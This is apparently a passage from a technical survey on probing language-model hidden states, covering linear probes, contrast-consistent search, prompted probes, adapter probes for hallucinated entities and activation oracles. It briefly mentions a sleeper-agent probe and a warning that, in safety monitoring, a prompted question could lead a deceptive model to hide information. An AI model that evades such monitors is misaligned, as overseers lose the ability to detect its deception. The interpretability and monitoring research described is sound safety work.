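For short passages about ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues instead found that averaging across tokens beat using the last token at most layers of Llama-3-8B. In a long text, though, averaging dilutes a concept that takes up only a sentence or two. Averaging gave 87 per cent accuracy even at layer 0, where the vectors depend only on which tokens occur, so most of the labels in the ambition set are predictable from vocabulary alone. A good score with averaging should therefore be compared with the score of the same probe at layer 0.

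Another version of maximum pooling takes the maximum of each coordinate across tokens and then fits a probe to the result. This makes sense when each coordinate has its own meaning, as the features of a sparse autoencoder are meant to. The coordinates of a raw hidden state usually don't, and Tillman and Mossing found that this version worked poorly on raw hidden states, as did Kantamneni and colleagues.

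### Three ways to fit the weights

Logistic regression chooses w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. With y = 1 for true statements and y = 0 for false ones, it minimises

(1/n) Σ −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where the sum runs over the n training examples, p is the probe's output, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The last term is the penalty. When a hidden state has more coordinates than there are examples, some flat boundary can nearly always separate the training labels perfectly. Without a penalty, the fit would keep lengthening w to push every p closer to 0 or 1. An alternative penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which suits features that mean something individually.

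Published studies use very different penalties. In the scikit-learn software library, the setting C is the inverse of the penalty's strength. Tillman and Mossing found C = 0.001 best for raw hidden states, while Mrykhin and Malykh used C = 1, a penalty a thousand times weaker. The right value depends on the size of the hidden states and the number of examples, so copying one from another study is risky. Testing powers of ten on the validation set takes little compute.

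Difference in means is the subtraction of averages behind the sleeper-agent probe, and it needs no optimisation. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average hidden states of the true and false statements, the weights are

w = μ₊ − μ₋,

and b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 puts the boundary halfway between the averages.

Linear discriminant analysis corrects this direction for the spread of the data:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies around its class average and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which hidden states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label.

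A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the true statements have mean (1, 1) and the false ones (−1, −1). In both classes the coordinates follow normal distributions with variances 1 and 9 and no covariance. The difference in means is (2, 2), which weights both coordinates equally. The discriminant direction is (2/1, 2/9), so the first coordinate gets nine times the weight of the second. For any weights w, the AUROC is

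Φ(gap / (√2 × SD)),

where "gap" is the difference between the two classes' average scores, SD is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Direction | Gap | SD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 1) | 4 | √10 ≈ 3.16 | 0.81 |
| First coordinate alone, (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Linear discriminant, (9, 1) | 20 | √90 ≈ 9.49 | 0.93 |

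Difference in means does worse than using the first coordinate alone, because the second coordinate adds more noise than information. The discriminant does slightly better than the first coordinate alone because it gives the second a small weight. No linear probe can do better than the discriminant on these data. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also finds the discriminant direction, given unlimited data and classes with the same covariance.

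In 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from only 1,496 statements has no inverse. The standard remedy is to add a constant γ to each diagonal entry. In the example, γ = 7 changes the variances from 1 and 9 to 8 and 16, so the first coordinate gets only twice the weight of the second. As γ grows, the discriminant direction approaches the difference in means.

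### When the less accurate direction is better

In the example, the discriminant is the obvious choice for classification but a worse one for steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden states to change what the model does. A step along the difference in means can move the average false statement from (−1, −1) exactly to the average true one at (1, 1). If a researcher instead moves it along the discriminant's direction, (9, 1), until its score matches that of the average true statement, it ends up at about (1.20, −0.76). Its second coordinate is then still close to the average for false statements. The discriminant gives that coordinate little weight because it is noisy, although the class means differ as much in it as in the first.

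Marks and Tegmark describe a similar problem with logistic regression. Suppose the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for another feature that is unrelated to truth in the data. Logistic regression tilts w away from the other feature to reduce interference, so w no longer points along the truth direction. Difference in means avoids this tilt because the other feature averages out. If that feature is more common among the true statements, it doesn't average out and becomes part of the estimated direction.

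Marks and Tegmark compared the logistic regression and difference-in-means directions by fitting both probes to the city statements, then using each direction to shift the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words. An effect of 1 would mean that the model labelled these statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. In Llama-2-13B, the effect was 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.77 for difference in means, although the two classified such statements about equally well. In Llama-2-70B, the effects were 0.55 and 0.58, so the advantage of difference in means depends on the model.

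### Standardised features

A penalty treats all weights alike, which favours coordinates with a large spread, since a small weight on them already changes the score a lot. To remove this advantage, researchers often standardise each coordinate before fitting:

z_j = (h_j − m_j) / s_j,

where m_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j in the training set. If the fit on standardised features gives weights v and constant c, the same probe on raw hidden states has

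w_j = v_j / s_j and b = c − Σ v_j m_j / s_j.

The two versions give every example the same score, but the raw direction can be very different. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.01, and the fit gives both a standardised weight of 0.5. The raw weights are 0.25 and 50, so w points almost entirely along a coordinate that hardly varies. The cosine similarity between w and another probe's direction would then depend mostly on that coordinate. The probe is also fragile, because if the second coordinate shifts by 0.1 on a new kind of text, the score moves by 5, enough to take p from 0.08 to 0.92.

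Steering along w would be worse, because a step of length 1 would move the second coordinate by about 100 standard deviations. For steering, the conversion goes the other way, so a step of v in standardised space becomes a step with coordinates s_j v_j in raw space, here (1, 0.005). Researchers can also drop coordinates with almost no variance, or divide the whole hidden state by a single number, which adjusts the overall scale without changing any direction.

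Standardising can also turn one fitting method into another. In the two-dimensional example, if we divide each feature by its standard deviation within the classes, take the difference in means and map it back to the original scale, we get weights in the ratio 9 to 1, the same as the discriminant. Ordinary standardisation uses the spread of all the examples together, which includes the gap between the classes, and gives 5 to 1. A study that reports a "difference in means" should therefore state whether it standardised the features first.

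### Comparisons across many concepts

On real hidden states, the choice between these methods often matters little for detection. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 passages that expressed it, and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary answers served as negative examples. The test sets also contained harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. The average AUROC was 0.942 for difference in means and 0.940 for a linear probe trained with the logistic loss, which was not a significant difference. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so most of these concepts were easy to detect from vocabulary.

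The same two methods differed much more at steering. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, how well they followed the instruction and how fluent they were. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings. Difference in means scored 0.239 and the linear probe 0.098, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Wu and colleagues describe the pooling in the detection experiment inconsistently, as a maximum over tokens in their methods and as a mean in their results.

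Sparse autoencoders did badly in AxBench. When Wu and colleagues picked an autoencoder's feature by its published description, its AUROC for detection was 0.695. Using the training labels to pick the feature raised this to 0.917, so much of the problem lay in the descriptions. The autoencoders also scored below difference in means for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that result, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

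To test the autoencoders more fairly at detection, Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to as many as 128 features at once. Even then, an autoencoder probe did best on validation data in only 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the autoencoder probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. The autoencoder probes made no meaningful difference when training examples were scarce or one label was rare.

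An earlier report from Anthropic researchers found a small advantage for autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that pooling may explain it. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones on 2.2 per cent of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when the autoencoder probes could take each feature's maximum over all tokens and the ordinary probes still read only the last one. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could use attention pooling, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from reading more tokens. Tillman and Mossing found autoencoders more useful on their own tasks, but they didn't try attention pooling on the raw hidden states.

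### Fitting without labels

Researchers cannot always label examples, particularly when people cannot check the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses a rule of logic instead of labels. The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". Exactly one is correct, but no label shows which.

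So that the probe cannot simply detect the words "yes" and "no", Burns and colleagues first subtract the average "yes" state from all the "yes" states and the average "no" state from all the "no" states. They then fit a linear probe p by minimising the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small only when one of them is close to zero, which rules out the trivial solution in which both are always 0.5. The resulting probe separates the answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is correct. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

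Contrast-consistent search was 71.2 per cent accurate on average over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7 per cent. In one experiment, starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but did not reduce the accuracy of contrast-consistent search.

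Farquhar and colleagues object in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that features other than knowledge satisfy the same rule, and that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent. The first claim follows from the formula. Suppose every question comes with a stranger's opinion about the answer. Exactly one of the two texts agrees with the stranger, so a probe with p = 1 for agreement and p = 0 for disagreement makes both terms zero. A perfect truth probe also makes them zero, so the formula does not favor it.

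Subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference, which is between "yes" and "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. To identify what the method has found, researchers still need some labelled examples, or a set of questions for which truth and the other candidate features predict different answers.

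### Prompting the model before probing

The probes described so far use hidden states from a model processing a text with no question about it. Tillman and Mossing also tried adding a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and probing the state at the final token, just before the model answers yes or no. They call this prompted probing and tested it on harassment, violence, the sentiment of film reviews, and whether GPT-4o's answers to obscure factual questions were wrong.

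Prompted probes generally needed the fewest labelled examples, and their advantage over ordinary last-token probes was largest when labels were scarce. The model's own yes-or-no answer was a strong baseline that needed no training. With enough data, all the probes could beat it, most clearly at recognizing wrong answers to the factual questions. On that task, the prompted probe must have used information beyond the answer the model was about to give.

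Adding a question requires extra computation for every text, although a monitor can process the text once and then append a different short question for each concept. As with an adapter, a good score doesn't show that the information was in the model's ordinary states, because the model may compute whether a passage is violent only because the question was added. Tillman and Mossing also warn that, in safety monitoring, the question could prompt a deceptive model to hide information.

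The prompt can also be trained. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few vectors among the text's input embeddings and train them together with the probe, keeping the model's weights fixed. With five such vectors and d = 4,096, the readout has 24,577 trainable parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. For Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.762 to 0.856. The trained vectors reliably improved on a linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was the smallest model on medical questions, where both methods were close to chance.

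Some of the gain may come from unequal tuning, because Mrykhin and Malykh adjusted the number and position of the extra vectors but kept the linear probe's penalty at C = 1. Training is also much slower because every step runs the whole model again. It took about 85 minutes on one GPU for Qwen3-8B on trivia, and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on mathematics problems.

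## Training low-rank adapters together with a probe

A linear probe reduces a hidden state to one number. Some properties need more than one number, and others are hard to read from the states the model ordinarily produces. Researchers can project the unmodified states onto several directions, or train adapters that change the states before the probe reads them. Both methods use low-rank matrices, but a projection's rank limits the whole readout, while an adapter's rank limits only one of the model's many steps of computation.

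### A projection that measures grammar

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether hidden states contain the grammar of a whole sentence. Linguists draw this grammar as a parse tree, in which lines connect words that depend on each other. The distance between two words is the number of lines on the path between them. A blog post about the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Chef" is one line away from "was", while "store" is four lines away, although it is right next to "was" in the sentence.

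The structural probe is a matrix P with k rows and d columns. It turns each hidden state into k numbers and predicts the distance between words i and j as

‖P(h_i − h_j)‖².

Training adjusts P to minimise the average difference between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words, while the model's weights stay fixed.

A single row is not enough to match the distances in a tree. In a chain of three words, u–v–w, neighboring words are 1 apart and the two end words are 2 apart. One row maps each word to a point on a line. If u is at 0 and v is at 1, then w has to be at 0 or 2, so its squared distance from u is 0 or 4, not 2. With two rows, the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) give squared distances that match all three exactly. An exact match for a tree of n words takes n − 1 dimensions, one for each edge.

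Hewitt and Manning connected the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, and counted how many of the links in the linguists' tree it contained. For BERT-large, an older model whose attention runs in both directions, the best layer recovered 82.5 per cent. Simply linking each word to the next recovered 48.9 per cent. A probe on the output of an untrained network with random weights recovered 59.8 per cent, so a good part of the score does not depend on what a model has learned. Raising the probe's rank k above 64 or 128 did not improve the results, although BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions.

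The form of the readout also affects the score. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compares the structural probe with an equally small parser. The parser recovered more of the lines in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 percentage points in English. Hewitt and Manning expected other readouts to parse better than the structural probe. They designed it to test a stricter hypothesis, that one projection gives the right distance for every pair of words. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses the structural probe, fitting a projection with 64 rows at every layer of newer models.

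### Adapters in the layers before the probe

Researchers fit an adapter probe by training the linear probe's w and b together with the matrices A and B of every adapter, while keeping the original weights frozen. Adapters above the probe's layer would not help detection because they cannot affect the hidden state h that the probe reads.

Training follows gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the loss. For an example with label y, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the hidden state is

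(p − y)w.

The adapters learn from the probe's loss only through this expression. For a true statement, p − y is negative, so a training step changes the adapters to move h along w, and for a false statement it moves h the other way. Training also turns w towards whatever already separates the two classes. Fitting a probe to a frozen model can only find an existing gap between true and false statements, whereas training adapters can also widen or create one.

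Let g be the gradient at the output of an adapted matrix with input x. The chain rule then gives

gradient for B = (α/r) g(Ax)ᵀ, and gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀg xᵀ.

Since B starts at zero, the gradient for A is zero on the first step and only B changes. If A also started at zero, neither would ever change. Similarly, if the probe's weight vector w starts at zero, the gradients for the adapters are zero until w changes. Because the model starts unchanged, any improvement on the training data over the best probe on the frozen model at that layer must come from changes to the hidden states.

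The scaling factor α/r needs little tuning. With the Adam optimiser, changing α has about the same effect as changing the learning rate, so Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and left it there.

An adapter's placement determines what it can change. In attention, the query and key matrices control which earlier tokens a position copies information from, and the value and output matrices control what information is copied. Adapters there could bring more information about "Madrid" to the end of the statement, where a truth probe reads it. Adapters in the MLP change only how the model processes information already at a position. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, for simplicity, but more recent studies often adapt both parts.

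### Counting the trainable numbers

An adapter of rank 16 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16 × 4,096 numbers in A and as many in B, or 131,072 in total. With adapters on four such matrices in each of 32 layers, the count is

131,072 × 4 × 32 = 16,777,216.

The linear probe at the end has 4,097 trainable parameters. The adapters add only about 0.2 per cent to an 8-billion-parameter model, but they make the readout about 4,000 times larger. Training them on the 1,496 city statements would mean fitting more than 11,000 parameters per statement.

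### Why a low rank does not keep the change small

An adapter of rank r can shift the output of its own matrix along only r directions, but later hidden states can change along many more because the layers in between are nonlinear.

Suppose a rank-one adapter adds (1, 1) to a two-dimensional state, and the next step sets negative coordinates to zero, as some MLPs do. The state (2, −3) becomes (3, −2), so the result is (3, 0) instead of (2, 0), a change of (1, 0). The state (−3, 2) becomes (−2, 3), so the result is (0, 3) instead of (0, 2), a change of (0, 1). The adapter adds the same vector to both states, but the results change in different directions because the next step sets a different coordinate to zero in each.

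Attention spreads the change across more directions of the hidden state. A rank-one change to a query matrix can make a position read from a different token, and the resulting change in its hidden state depends on what the two tokens contain. Every other adapted layer adds more directions. A structural probe with 64 rows uses at most 64 dimensions of the hidden state for any text, but a rank-16 adapter does not limit the states that reach the probe to 16 dimensions. The adapter's success therefore does not show that the concept occupies 16 dimensions.

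### Labels for invented names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained adapter probes to flag invented people, dates, references and similar details as a model writes. They collected long answers to fact-seeking questions about medicine, law, biography and many other topics. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in their main training set.

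To check the labels, they had a human annotator review 50 entities. The annotator agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of them, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. They also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of these (80.6 per cent) and wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the entities it extracted from unaltered text. It missed the other 175 errors because it did not pick out the passages containing them for checking.

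Errors at this rate could severely limit the measured score. Suppose that 30 per cent of the entities are invented, and that Claude flags all of them plus a random 15.8 per cent of the correct ones. About 27 per cent of the "hallucinated" labels would then be wrong, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.87. But the best adapter probe scored 0.905 on one test set, so either Claude makes fewer errors on real answers, more than 30 per cent of the entities are invented, or Claude's errors follow a pattern the probe has partly learned.

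When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test answers, the probes' AUROCs rose by about 0.01. This suggests that the probes had not merely learned the quirks of Claude 4 Sonnet, the first labelling model, although two models from the same company may share some errors.

### Training on tokens and spans

The probe estimates the probability that each token belongs to a hallucinated entity, but Claude's labels apply to whole spans. In the span "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Training the probe to give every token in the span a high score would teach it to flag "born in" as well.

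Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses. If ℓ(y, p) is the logistic loss for one prediction, they minimise

(1 − ω) Σ c_i ℓ(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ ℓ(y_s, max p_i in span s),

where the first sum runs over tokens and the second over spans. The weight c_i is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for all others, which are far more numerous. For a hallucinated span whose three tokens score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the token losses add up to 4.71 before weighting, but the span loss is only 0.11, because one high score is enough. For a supported span, the span loss is small only if every token scores low.

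During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first every token contributes to the gradient, which makes learning stable, but by the end only the highest-scoring token in each span does.

The adapters also affect the model's later layers and therefore what it writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues add a penalty with weight λ, so the total loss is

(1 − λ) × probe loss + λ × penalty.

They tried two penalties, the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the adapted and original models. The KL divergence is zero when those probabilities are identical.

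### What the adapters added

The probes read the hidden state about 95 per cent of the way through the model, and the adapters are in every layer before that point. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. For Llama-3.3-70B, the linear and adapter probes compare as follows, with recall measured at a false positive rate of 10 per cent.

| Test set | AUROC, linear | AUROC, adapters | Recall, linear | Recall, adapters |
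|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.645 | 0.723 |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.688 | 0.648 |

At the recall measured on LongFact, if a long answer contained 10 invented entities and 40 correct ones, the adapter probe would flag about seven of the invented entities and four of the correct ones. The linear probe would flag six or seven of the invented entities and also four of the correct ones.

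Most of the improvement over earlier methods did not need adapters. Semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.714 on LongFact. The linear probe alone scored 0.153 higher, and adding adapters brought the total gain to 0.191. The comparison is uneven because semantic entropy, unlike the probe, uses no labels. The simple methods also scored much higher on short answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.938 and the linear probe 0.918.

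On MATH, the adapters raised the AUROC slightly but lowered recall by four points. The drop could be chance, because the test has only 500 problems and recall depends on the smaller number that the model got wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, recall rose from 0.574 to 0.691.

The TriviaQA results call for some caution because Obeso and colleagues pooled training answers from all their models but separated training and test questions only within each model. A test question for one model could therefore appear in the training data with another model's answer, and a readout with millions of parameters can exploit such repetition more easily than a smaller one. HealthBench doesn't have this problem because it supplied no training data. The adapters' gain there was 0.033, close to the 0.038 on LongFact.

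Training data mattered more than adapters in one comparison. Linear probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on short answers by less than 0.05.

### Detection and unchanged behaviour

Obeso and colleagues measured how well different penalties preserved the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 compared each adapted model's answers with the original's, so a win rate of 50 per cent means equal quality. The researchers also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

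| Readout | KL divergence | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 0.854 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9 | 63.4 | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4 | 67.4 | 0.894 |
| Adapters, next-token penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2 | 72.1 | 0.888 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5 | 67.6 | 0.894 |
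| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 0.890 |

Most of the experiments used the next-token penalty with λ = 0.01, so the main detection score for the 8-billion-parameter model comes from an adapted version that GPT-4.1 preferred to the original only about a third of the time. The KL penalty with λ = 0.5 is a much better compromise, since it keeps 90 per cent of the gain in AUROC and nearly all of the original behaviour. Its win rate of 52.8 per cent is not good evidence that the adapters improved the model, because the win rate was 46.3 per cent with λ = 0.9999, when the adapted model should be almost identical to the original.

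Some models with lightly penalised adapters expressed uncertainty more often when the probe read the final layer. One cited a study on collagen and then wrote that it could not find the study. Obeso and colleagues describe these examples as anecdotal, but the examples show that training a detector can also change the behaviour it is meant to detect.

Users can avoid this trade-off by letting the original model write the answer and then running the adapted copy over the finished text. This leaves the answer unchanged, but it requires a second pass and the warning comes only after the answer is written. A probe that runs during generation can stop an answer before the user sees it. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Obeso and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B abstain whenever a token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9 to 50.4 per cent, but the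 share of questions it answered fell from 76.1 to 19.1 per cent. Correct answers therefore fell from about 21 to about 10 per hundred questions.

### Finding errors in another model's text

Obeso and colleagues also ran each adapter probe on answers that other models had written. Across five models, the AUROCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on answers from the probe's own model. An adapter probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did about equally well when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B instead of its own model.

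When a probe is applied to text from another model, it has no access to the hidden states of the model that wrote it. It can use only the text itself and what the reading model has learned about the subject. The probes performed only slightly worse on other models' text, which suggests that they rely mostly on this information and little on signs of uncertainty found only in the writing model's hidden states. Larger models made better detectors, which is consistent with their having learned more facts. But Obeso and colleagues point out that larger models also had more adapter parameters, which they did not control for.

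### What the gain does not show

The gain of 0.038 on LongFact could mean that the adapters made existing information readable, or that they learned from the labels which kinds of claim are usually false. Or perhaps any readout with more trainable parameters would have done better, even on unchanged hidden states.

The comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the adapter probe has thousands of times as many trainable parameters as the linear probe and also changes the model. A large nonlinear probe on frozen states would show how much of the gain comes from size alone. Further controls, such as training the same adapters on arbitrary labels, are needed to determine whether adapters make existing information easier to read or add new information to the model.

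One result suggests that performance also depends on how the model's answer is obtained. Obeso and colleagues trained adapters to make the model answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination. The adapted model did only marginally better than the unadapted one, which scored between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers. They had optimised the prompt before adding the adapters, so a different set-up might have done better.

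### Training the writer and the detector together

In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) want training to change what the model writes, whereas Obeso and colleagues treat such changes as a side effect to keep small. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system adds retrieved documents to the prompt and the model should base its answer on them. They count a claim as a hallucination if the documents do not support it.

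To keep the models from answering from memory, Ridder and colleagues wrote questions about facts whose Wikipedia references date from after May 23, 2024. About half of the 4,623 prompts included the passage with the answer, and the rest included only similar passages that lacked the answer. Four models produced 18,492 responses, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the hallucinated tokens. One person checked 100 responses and largely agreed with its labels.

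The detector reads the middle layer. It is a small neural network rather than a linear probe, so the design is a close relative of the adapter probe. The adapters have rank 32 and α = 16, which gives a scaling factor of 0.5. The loss is

next-token loss + λ × detection loss,

with λ = 1, and both terms cover only the tokens of the response.

For Llama-2-7B, the AUROC for separating hallucinated from supported tokens at the middle layer rose from 0.789 to 0.896 after training. The share of the model's answers containing a hallucination fell from 57.0 to 13.3 per cent. When the documents did not contain the answer, it fell from 70.9 to 11.1 per cent, largely because the model more often declined to answer. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, hallucinated in only 5.6 per cent of its answers before training and 3.6 per cent afterwards.

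As a control, Ridder and colleagues trained adapters on reference answers without a detector. The hallucination rate of Llama-2-7B then fell only to 43.8 per cent, and its hidden states did not separate the tokens any better. This suggests that the detection loss helped, but the two conditions also differ in their training text, because the control used reference answers while the next-token loss in the formula for joint training runs over the annotated responses. Joint training with λ = 0 would have isolated the effect of the detection loss.

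Preserving the model's ability to write makes detection only slightly worse. With Qwen3-4B, Ridder and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.927 from joint training, 0.931 when they trained only for detection, and 0.937 when they also moved the detector to the last layer.

Ridder and colleagues also compared their detector with an older adapter probe from Obeso and colleagues. The new detector averaged 0.864 for whole responses across four sets of questions, and the older probe averaged 0.831. One of the four sets is the test half of Ridder and colleagues' own data, and without it the averages are nearly equal, at 0.835 and 0.831. The detectors also ran on different models and had learned different definitions of hallucination, so the comparison is weak evidence of which training method is better. Ridder and colleagues did not test whether joint training worsened the models' performance on unrelated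 tasks.

### Adapters of rank one as readable directions

The adapters so far serve a probe that comes after them. At rank one, an adapter contains something like a probe itself. Its matrix A has a single row a, B has a single column b, and the adapted matrix computes

Wx + α(a·x)b.

The product a·x is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, like a linear probe's score without the constant term. The adapter shifts the output along b in proportion to a·x.

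This interpretation depends on the adapter having rank one, which leaves only the length and sign of a arbitrary. At higher ranks, the rows of A have no fixed meaning, because we can replace them with mixtures of each other without changing the adapted model: for any invertible matrix M, (BM⁻¹)(MA) = BA.

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used rank-one adapters to study what a model learns when it trains on step-by-step reasoning. They put an adapter on each of seven matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-32B and trained the adapters on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. Each of the 448 adapters gives one readable number per token.

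These adapters recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement that came from retraining all the weights. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, they recovered 73 per cent, solving 8 additional problems compared with 11 for full retraining. On MATH500, they raised accuracy from 83.4 to 91.0 per cent, while full retraining raised it to 92.2.

To find out what each adapter responds to, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages with the strongest values of a·x and had a language model describe what they had in common. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", which often comes before the model revises its reasoning. Another responded to single-letter variables in mathematics. The language model rated 22 per cent of the adapters as having one clear meaning, about the same as for individual MLP neurons. It gave the same rating to 62 per cent of the features from a sparse autoencoder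 trained on all 448 values, which suggests that many concepts are spread over several adapters.

A rank-one adapter is part of the model's computation by design, unlike a probe's direction, which may play no part in it. Training kept the adapter because it helped to predict the reasoning text, but researchers have to guess its meaning afterwards. With a probe, the label is known from the start. Ward and colleagues confirmed that the adapters matter as a group. Removing all the MLP adapters lowered performance on one test below that of the original model, while removing the attention adapters did less damage.

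Attempts to steer the model along single directions were inconclusive. The steps had to be more than 50 times the normal size to have a noticeable effect, and at that size the model tended to write "Wait" over and over. The study also covers only one model. The inputs x come from layers that other adapters have already changed, so a·x does not measure the original model.

### When to keep the model frozen

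A frozen probe is the right choice for finding out what a model's own hidden states contain, since an adapter probe reads the states of an altered model. It is also safer with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples, unless a good held-out test shows that adapters help. It takes much less compute when there are many concepts to read. A hundred linear probes on one layer have 409,700 trainable numbers in total and can all use the hidden states from a single pass. A hundred separately trained adapter probes would need a hundred passes, because each set of adapters produces different states.

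Adapters are more attractive when detection is the only goal, labels are plentiful, and an extra pass or a small change in the model's output is acceptable. In the LongFact test, they caught about 72 of every 100 invented entities instead of 65, with the same rate of false alarms. Fitting the linear probe first still makes sense because it takes little time once the hidden states are saved. If it falls short, a nonlinear probe on the same states can show whether a larger readout is enough before anyone changes the model.

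## Training an adapter to answer questions about hidden states

A linear probe or an adapter probe detects one concept, so each new concept needs new labels and training. Researchers train a question-answering adapter once and can then ask about many concepts in plain language. They insert hidden states from the target model into the input of a second copy of that model and ask, for example, "Is this statement true?" The copy generates an answer as text. These answers are harder to trust than a probe's output because the copy is itself a language model, and its answer may be a guess or come from its existing knowledge instead of the hidden states.

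### From saved states to a written answer

An unmodified model can sometimes describe inserted states, which the Patchscopes method relies on, but its training did not prepare it to do so. Barez and colleagues say later work tried to fix this weakness through training. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) put an instruction, for example to act like a pirate, before an ordinary message and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. The target model processes the instruction and message together. Even if researchers save only the states at the message, which does not mention pirates, those states can carry information from the instruction because attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. A copy of the target model learns to use this information to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

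*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extends this design to a much wider range of training data and calls the trained copy an activation oracle. For the running example, one training step goes as follows.

1. Run the target model on "Madrid is in Peru" and save the hidden states from one layer, such as layer 18 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B.
2. Write a second prompt with the layer number, one placeholder token for each saved state, and the question "Is this statement true?"
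3. Run the copy on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved state to the copy's own hidden state at the matching placeholder.
4. Adjust the adapter to make the correct answer, "No", more probable.

If a_1, a_2, … are the tokens of the correct answer, training minimises

−Σ log p(a_t | question, inserted states, a_1, …, a_(t−1)).

The copy differs from the target model only in its adapter, so Karvonen and colleagues keep one model in memory and switch the adapter off when they need hidden states from the target.

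### Matching the length of the inserted state

Hidden states from different layers and models can have very different lengths. Karvonen and colleagues therefore rescale each saved state v to the length of the copy's own state h before adding it:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

For example, if h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (20, 0), the result is (8, 4). A saved state of (2, 0) gives the same result, so the copy receives only the direction of v. A linear probe's score also depends on the length of v.

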